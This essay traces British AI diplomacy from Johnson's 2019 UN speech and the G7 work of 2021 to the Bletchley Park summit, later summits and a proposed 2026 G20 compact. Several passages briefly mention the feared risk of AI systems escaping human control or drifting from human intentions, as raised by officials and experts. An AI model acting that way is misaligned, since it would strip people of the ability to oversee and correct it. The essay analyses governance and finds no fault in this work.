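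The leaders noted that algorithms had "entrenched or amplified historic biases" and supported "harmonised principles of data collection" that would encourage organisations to correct bias in their systems. They did not say who would draft the principles or by when. The commitment addresses a problem close to Johnson's fear of an algorithm that cheats people out of a mortgage or an operation, but it seems to have come from the Gender Equality Advisory Council, a panel that the UK had revived for its presidency. *The 2021 UK G7 Presidency Report* (UK Government, 2021) lists bias in algorithms among six matters the council raised.

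The communiqué from Johnson's own G7 summit described GPAI's work as "advanced by the Canadian and French G7 Presidencies in 2018 and 2019". Johnson could have used it to claim a share of the credit, but did not. He also claimed little for the technology work as a whole. His foreword to the presidency report covers vaccines, climate change, girls' education and corporation tax, but not technical standards or the governance of AI.

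### What came of the promises

Officials set up the standards group within months. On 30 November 2021, the UK G7 Presidency reported that members had "established and progressed" a Digital Technical Standards Points of Contact Group and had identified standards of shared interest. The report did not name the standards.

The British standards group probably lasted until at least 2026. When the G7 (2026) digital ministers met in Paris on 29 May 2026, they welcomed the "continuation" of the work of contact groups on semiconductors and digital standards, but did not say when the standards group had begun. In March 2024, the G7 ministers had already recognised "the continued importance" of working together on technical standards. UK Government's *G7 Ministerial Declaration* (2024), a summary of what they signed, describes the semiconductors group as new but lists no new group on standards.

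The G7 working group has survived five changes of chair, which is respectable, but neither the 2021 statement nor the 2026 one gives an example of its influence, such as a standard it improved, a harmful proposal it stopped or a chair it helped to fill. The UK took a more tangible step at home. In his speech on GPAI, Philp described a pilot AI Standards Hub, led by the Alan Turing Institute with the National Physical Laboratory and the British Standards Institution, meant to increase Britain's contribution to global AI standards.

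The data roadmap led to meetings, as intended. The G7 data protection and privacy authorities' *Communique* (2021) records a two-day discussion that September, chaired by the UK's Information Commissioner. The roadmap also led to a business roundtable on data localisation and a series of workshops on data sharing. Germany, which chaired the G7 next, kept the roadmap's four areas in an action plan that the G7 digital ministers adopted in May 2022.

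Technology industry associations from the G7 countries were less impressed. In recommendations published by DIGITALEUROPE (2023), they supported the roadmap but saw "few concrete results" from the idea behind it. Cory (2023), in *How the G7 Can Use “Data Free Flow With Trust”*, complained that leading digital countries still could not show what "data free flow with trust" meant in practice. Companies that want data to move freely are bound to be impatient with governments that also have to protect privacy, but progress over four years was still slow.

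The only substantial text came from the OECD. On 14 December 2022, at the Gran Canaria meeting that also launched the Global Forum on Technology, ministers adopted a declaration on government access to personal data held by companies. Eurojust's *OECD Declaration on Government Access to Personal Data* (2023) says 38 countries and the EU adopted the declaration, which is not legally binding. Digital Policy Alert's *Adopted Declaration on Government Access to Personal Data* summarises its seven principles. Under these, a government that wants such data must have a legal basis, a legitimate aim and prior approval, and only authorised staff may handle the data. The rules must be transparent, somebody must oversee the system, and people must have a means of redress.

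These principles cover a subject that Johnson had raised and that the OECD's 2019 AI principles had left out. They would also rule out much of what he called digital authoritarianism, though only in countries that already rejected it. ICC's *Global business welcomes adoption of OECD Principles on Government Access* (2022) says the declaration took two years of talks, which for the first time included national security and law enforcement officials as well as privacy experts. The talks had therefore begun by about the end of 2020, before the UK took the G7 chair. The British role was modest, since the G7 ministers used the roadmap to encourage a project that others had started, and the UK then adopted the result along with the rest of the OECD.

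The G7 Research Group, a network of scholars and students based at the University of Toronto, has made the one independent attempt to measure whether governments kept their Carbis Bay promises. It gives each member 100 per cent for full compliance with a commitment, 50 for partial compliance and 0 for failure. Its *2021 G7 Cornwall Summit Final Compliance Report* (Kieffer and Regimbal, 2022) assessed 22 of the 429 commitments made at the summit. The only one from the digital passages was the promise to preserve an open internet, on which members averaged 88 per cent and the UK scored 100. The group did not score the commitments on standards bodies, algorithmic bias or GPAI.

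*G7 France*, a volume for the 2026 summit in Évian, puts the UK's compliance with the digital commitments assessed over the years at 90 per cent, the highest of any member, against an average of 74 per cent. But a country that already has an open internet can get a full score for preserving it without changing anything, so the UK's score for 2021 is weak evidence of the effect of that year's summit.

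### "Incoherent and muted"

Parliament's assessment was much harsher. The House of Commons Foreign Affairs Committee began an inquiry into technology and foreign policy in March 2021, which covered most of the G7 year. Its report, *Encoding values* (2022), was published on 8 July, the day after Johnson announced his resignation, and called the government's response to emerging technologies "incoherent and muted". The MPs found that ministers had neglected to develop a strategy for governing technology internationally. They called the government's position on technical standards unclear, and said the Foreign Office had engaged too little with international bodies, other states and companies. They warned that the UK risked becoming "a rule-taker rather than a rule-maker" and was being left out of talks between the US and the EU. They wanted one minister to have clear responsibility for the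 subject.

Tom Tugendhat, the Conservative MP who chaired the committee, said the threat from authoritarian states was "no dystopian fantasy" and that the government had so far neglected to address it. Johnson, the prime minister and leader of Tugendhat's party, had given the UN almost the same warning in 2019.

The committee was right that a strategy should say which standards the UK wants and what it would give up to get them. A year earlier, British ministers had persuaded the rest of the G7 to sign a framework on standards, but it was for sharing information and did not settle either question. The digital department had led that work, whereas the committee scrutinises the Foreign Office, which may partly explain why its criticism on standards seems at odds with the G7 agreement.

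The government replied on 24 October, after Johnson had left office. A Foreign Affairs Committee summary (2022) lists three main measures. The Foreign Office would open a Technology Centre of Expertise, expand its network of technology envoys and send officials on placements with technology companies. These measures addressed the complaint about engagement better than the one about strategy. Alicia Kearns, who had succeeded Tugendhat, welcomed them as "positive steps" but said the committee was still waiting for the government's International Technology Strategy. The strategy came out in 2023, and Rachovitsa describes Britain's later work on AI safety as consistent with it.

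## Did any of this lead to the Bletchley Park AI summit?

On 7 June 2023, within months of that strategy, Rishi Sunak, prime minister since the previous October, announced in Washington that the UK would host a summit on AI safety in the autumn. He was about to meet President Biden. The UK government's *UK to host first global summit on Artificial Intelligence* gave two main reasons: AI was developing extremely fast, and a week earlier dozens of leading experts had warned that it might endanger humanity in the way pandemics or nuclear weapons could.

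### From light touch to summit

In March 2023, a government white paper still proposed light-touch regulation to attract AI companies. *Is the government's approach to AI hardening?* (Hayward, 2023) reports that the government's position changed over the next few months, as scientists issued "apocalyptic warnings" and people panicked about ChatGPT. OpenAI had released it on 30 November 2022, exactly a year after the Future Tech Forum closed. Sunak met the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic on 24 May (UK government, *PM meeting with leading CEOs in AI*, 2023). He announced the summit two weeks later.

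The fullest first-hand account comes from Matt Clifford, a technology investor whom Sunak appointed to prepare the summit with Jonathan Black, a former deputy national security adviser. Clifford gave evidence to MPs six days after the summit closed, in the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee's *Governance of artificial intelligence (AI)* (2023). He said OpenAI had finished GPT-4, the model behind the paid version of ChatGPT, in the summer of 2022 at a rumoured cost of $60 million. He expected companies to release models in 2024 that had cost 10 to 100 times as much. More investment tended to produce more capable systems, but nobody, including the developers, could predict what a particular system would be able to do. Sunak wanted governments to meet before the 2024 models arrived.

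Clifford later told ChinaTalk, a newsletter and podcast, that much of what happened in 2023 followed from Sunak's belief that the time to act was limited and that the UK was nimble enough to use it. Clifford also thought it mattered that DeepMind was based in Britain, because politicians could talk to its researchers. He worked for Sunak and had some reason to flatter him, but the order of events supports his account.

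Sunak (2023), in *Prime Minister's speech on AI*, told an audience at the Royal Society a week before the summit that only the companies developing AI were testing its safety. He said that nobody needed to lose sleep yet over humanity losing control of AI, and that some experts thought it would never happen. But he said leaders had a responsibility to act when so many developers were themselves warning of the risk.

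### What Bletchley agreed

The summit took place on 1 and 2 November at Bletchley Park, the wartime codebreaking centre in Buckinghamshire. *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (UK government, 2023) lists 28 countries and the European Union. The signatories include China, the United States, India, Brazil, Nigeria and Saudi Arabia, but not Russia. New Zealand joined a year later.

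The declaration is mainly about "frontier" AI, meaning general-purpose models at least as capable as the most advanced of the day, and some specialised systems that could do similar harm. It warns of "serious, even catastrophic, harm", whether because people misuse these models or because developers fail to keep them in line with human intentions. The areas of greatest concern are cybersecurity and biotechnology. The signatories agreed to build a shared scientific understanding of the risks, develop their own policies in response and meet again in 2024. They also encouraged developers to be open about how they planned to measure and reduce the dangers, but imposed no duty on any company.

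Johnson had wanted common principles "above all", but the Bletchley Declaration mentions them only once. Its signatories noted that it could be relevant to cooperate, "where appropriate", on "common principles and codes of conduct". Clifford told MPs that this was the first time the US and China had both signed such a text. That may be true of texts on frontier AI, but both countries belong to the G20, which had adopted the OECD's AI principles in 2019.

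A smaller group reached a more demanding agreement on the second day. Sunak chaired a session for the G7 and a few like-minded countries, including Singapore, South Korea and Australia. Nine leading developers of language models agreed to let governments help test their next models for the most extreme risks before release. China took no part. Its minister attended a parallel session, where governments agreed to produce a scientific report on AI under the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio. Clifford said the UK had always planned this split, because Western and Chinese AI companies served separate markets and the tests required close cooperation on security. He told ChinaTalk that the global layer was "thin" and the Western one "quite thick".

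This was a sensible way to settle the choice Johnson had left open in 2019 between a broad coalition and one with shared values. The broad coalition signed a general statement, and the narrow one took on the work that needed trust. The drawback was that the more substantial agreement was not global.

Ciaran Martin, a former head of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, attended the first day. In the Blavatnik School of Government's *Optimists, doomers and securo-pragmatists*, he called both agreements "relatively thin on detail" and the event "more a conference than a summit". Still, he thought it had started a necessary conversation. He worried that attention to human extinction would draw effort away from more immediate dangers, as he believed talk of a "Cyber 9/11" had done in cyber security.

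### Looking for a link

No official document or participant's account appears to trace the summit to Johnson's speech or to the Future Tech Forum. The June announcement said the summit would build on recent discussions at the G7, the OECD and the Global Partnership on AI. *Iconic Bletchley Park to host UK AI Safety Summit in early November*, published by the UK government in August, added the Council of Europe, the UN and standards organisations to that list. Clifford left out the Future Tech Forum when he listed for MPs the places where governments had already discussed AI. The UK government's *Chair’s Summary of the AI Safety Summit 2023, Bletchley Park* (2023) calls the summit "the first of its kind".

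The June announcement did not name the OECD Global Forum on Technology, the London forum's successor, even though that forum had held its first meeting only the day before. The announcement's reference to "recent discussions" at the OECD may include that meeting, but if the government had seen the forum and the summit as parts of one project, it would surely have named the forum.

Politics could explain some of this silence. Sunak's resignation as chancellor in July 2022 had helped to bring Johnson down, and within days of the summit announcement the two men were quarrelling in public over Johnson's resignation honours. It would have been risky for an official to propose giving Johnson credit that week.

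Oliver Dowden is the best personal link between Johnson's summit and the one at Bletchley Park. He answered to Parliament for Johnson's summit in 2019 and chaired the G7 digital ministers in 2021. On 22 September 2023, as deputy prime minister, he went to the UN General Assembly to promote the AI summit. Johnson had promised his own summit there on 24 September 2019.

Dowden (2023), in *Deputy Prime Minister Oliver Dowden’s speech to the UN General Assembly*, made some of the same points as Johnson. He said AI would be a tool for both good and ill, complained that governments were falling behind, and mentioned in passing that states could use it to suppress their own people. But his main concern was that people would misuse the most advanced systems or lose control of them. Johnson had joked about terminators, but Dowden answered those who thought such risks were science fiction by quoting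 the statement in which hundreds of experts had ranked the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war.

Dowden mentioned neither the 2019 speech nor the forum, although he had been involved with both as well as the summit. UN News' *World must pass ‘AI stress test’, UK Deputy PM says, announcing summit* did not compare his speech with Johnson's either, though the same outlet had reported both. Dowden's involvement in all three projects is weak evidence that one caused the next, because ministers promote whatever their government is doing at the time.

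Some of the officials and advisers had also served under Johnson. Black had been the UK's "sherpa", or chief negotiator, for the G7 and G20, according to Edgar, and seems to have held that post when the UK hosted the Carbis Bay summit. Henry de Zoete, who led the UK's approach to Bletchley as Sunak's adviser on AI, had joined the Cabinet Office board in 2020, according to the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *Henry de Zoete*. These posts don't show that either of them worked on Johnson's promised summit.

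A more interesting connection to the summit comes from Johnson's staff, not his speech. James W. Phillips worked in Downing Street under Dominic Cummings, then Johnson's chief adviser. In The Spectator's *Mind games* (2023), he recalled that his team often spoke to AI researchers and became increasingly worried by what they heard. Some researchers thought they were much closer to superintelligent AI than the public knew, and did not know how to control it. Phillips gave these dangers as the reason for the Bletchley summit. He did not explain how his team's worries reached Sunak, and did not mention the UN speech. If his account is right, the worries of some of Johnson's staff were closer to the concerns of 2023 than Johnson's speech was.

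Bletchley's technical support came from a new Foundation Model Taskforce, later renamed the Frontier AI Taskforce, which had an initial £100 million. That money did not come from the Future Tech Forum, whose work had passed to the OECD. The UK government's *Tech entrepreneur Ian Hogarth to lead UK's AI Foundation Model Taskforce* says the taskforce was modelled on the Vaccine Taskforce, which Johnson's government had set up in 2020 to buy coronavirus vaccines. In February 2023, Sunak created a new technology department, which took over the digital teams from the department that had run the London forum. Those teams could have passed on lessons from the forum, but nobody seems to have recorded any.

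The subject and the guests changed as well:

| | Johnson's speech, 2019 | Future Tech Forum, 2021 | Bletchley Park, 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subject | All emerging technology | Mainly the internet, data, health and climate | Frontier AI |
| Main worries | Surveillance, censorship and unaccountable algorithms | Authoritarian control of the internet and public distrust of data sharing | Misuse of AI and loss of control over it |
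| Governments | All UN members invited | Over 20 like-minded democracies | 28 countries, including China, and the EU |
| Agreed text | Common global principles proposed | None | A declaration on AI risks |

The summit had some overlap with Johnson's call. Clifford told MPs that bias and discrimination counted as safety risks and that the summit had discussed them, which is close to Johnson's question about pleading with an algorithm. The declaration also mentions human rights, privacy and transparency, but not democracy, which may have made it easier for China to sign.

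### Habit or shock?

The case for continuity is that in 2019, 2021 and 2023, British ministers argued that governments were falling behind technology and that the UK should bring them together. Brexit gave them an extra motive, since a country outside the EU needs other ways to show influence. In the June 2023 announcement, the government said that leaving had allowed Britain to act "more quickly and agilely" on AI. Officials may also have learned from the London forum, which produced no agreed text. Bletchley did produce one, and other countries had already offered to host the next two meetings.

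But the habit of hosting is older than Johnson's speech. William Hague, as foreign secretary, hosted a conference on cyberspace in London on 1 and 2 November 2011, and other governments held follow-up conferences in Budapest, Seoul, The Hague and New Delhi. If this habit explains Bletchley, it probably explains Johnson's invitation too. In that case, the speech was an earlier example of the habit, and the summit did not depend on it.

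The case against a link is much stronger. In the UK government's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023), ministers called the release of ChatGPT "a Sputnik moment for humanity". Every step between the white paper in March 2023 and the summit in November would still make sense if Johnson had never given his speech. But it is hard to see what would have brought 28 governments to Buckinghamshire to discuss the loss of human control without ChatGPT and the warnings from AI companies. The Future Tech Forum, a British technology summit held before ChatGPT's release, offers a rough test of this. Participants there hardly discussed the dangers of advanced AI.

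China's signature also depended on timing. Clifford told ChinaTalk that China had felt well behind in AI in 2023, so it was willing to talk. He was not sure the UK could have got even the thin declaration six months later.

### After Bletchley

*AI Safety Summit 2023*, a copy of a Wikipedia article, lists the later hosts as Seoul in 2024, Paris in 2025 and New Delhi in 2026, with Geneva to follow in 2027. The UK co-hosted the Seoul summit in May 2024. Sixteen AI companies promised to publish how they assess severe risks and what level of risk they would consider intolerable. Ten countries and the EU agreed to link their AI safety institutes in a network. These commitments were useful but covered only the most capable AI.

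The statement from Paris in February 2025 was closer to what Johnson had asked for. It called for AI to be open, inclusive, transparent, ethical and safe, and about 60 countries and international bodies endorsed it, including China, France and India. The UK and the United States refused to sign. The British government said the text lacked practical clarity on global governance and did not adequately address national security. The text was vague, so this complaint was reasonable, but it would also have applied to most of Johnson's speech. If the government had still wanted broad principles backed by a broad coalition, it could have signed.

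By then the summits were moving away from Bletchley's subject, AI safety. France called its meeting the AI Action Summit, and India called its meeting the AI Impact Summit.

The AI Safety Institute has probably been a more lasting tool of British diplomacy than the summits. The UK government's *Prime Minister launches new AI Safety Institute* describes it as the permanent form of the taskforce and says the US and Singapore had agreed to partner with it. The government renamed it the AI Security Institute in February 2025. In July 2026, according to the UK government's *AI to power change at the heart of government*, responsibility for it moved to a new office serving the prime minister and the cabinet. The institute tests models, so it can offer other governments expertise. Agreed tests could in time become technical standards, and Clifford had hoped for common standards on when a model is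 safe to release.

On 22 September 2026 Andy Burnham, who had become prime minister in July, gave his first speech to the UN General Assembly. Stan (2026), in *'Rise to this moment'*, reported that Burnham would put AI at the centre of the UK's G20 presidency in 2027 and aim for a single set of global principles and standards. Johnson had asked the same assembly for much the same thing seven years earlier, and the summits in between had evidently not produced it. A few hours before Burnham spoke, Donald Trump had told the assembly that the US rejected any global scheme to control AI.

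Burnham gave more detail to a parliamentary committee on 30 November. The UK government's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026) says he wants the G20 to agree a "Manchester Compact", based on the principle that humans must always keep control of AI. It would have four parts:

- AI should do what people want, and people should be able to tell when it is going wrong and step in.
- Developers should be open about the risks and quick to report incidents.
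- Independent experts should be able to check how developers manage those risks.
- The public should have grounds for confidence that AI is a force for good, and dangerous uses should stay out of the wrong hands.

Burnham also offered the AI Security Institute's expertise to other countries, and the institute is to publish details of new international standards before the G20 meets in Miami.

The second and third parts are more precise than anything Johnson proposed, and they would give some force to his wish for transparency. But the compact covers only AI, and its four parts do not mention surveillance or censorship. The first part may be the hardest to keep, because governments could promise to keep control before anyone knows how to do it. The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026) reported the institute's warning that current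 safety methods have "significant limitations" and that there is no reliable proof they will work on more powerful systems.

Stanciuc (2026), in *Andy Burnham seeks global AI deal via UK G20 presidency*, wrote that Burnham presented himself as an honest broker. Krasodomski (2026), in *How the UK should push for safer AI*, argued that the plan needs both the US and China. Burnham also has a problem at home. According to Breese (2026), in *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety*, his government was still struggling in October to agree how far its own rules should go and which risks they should address.
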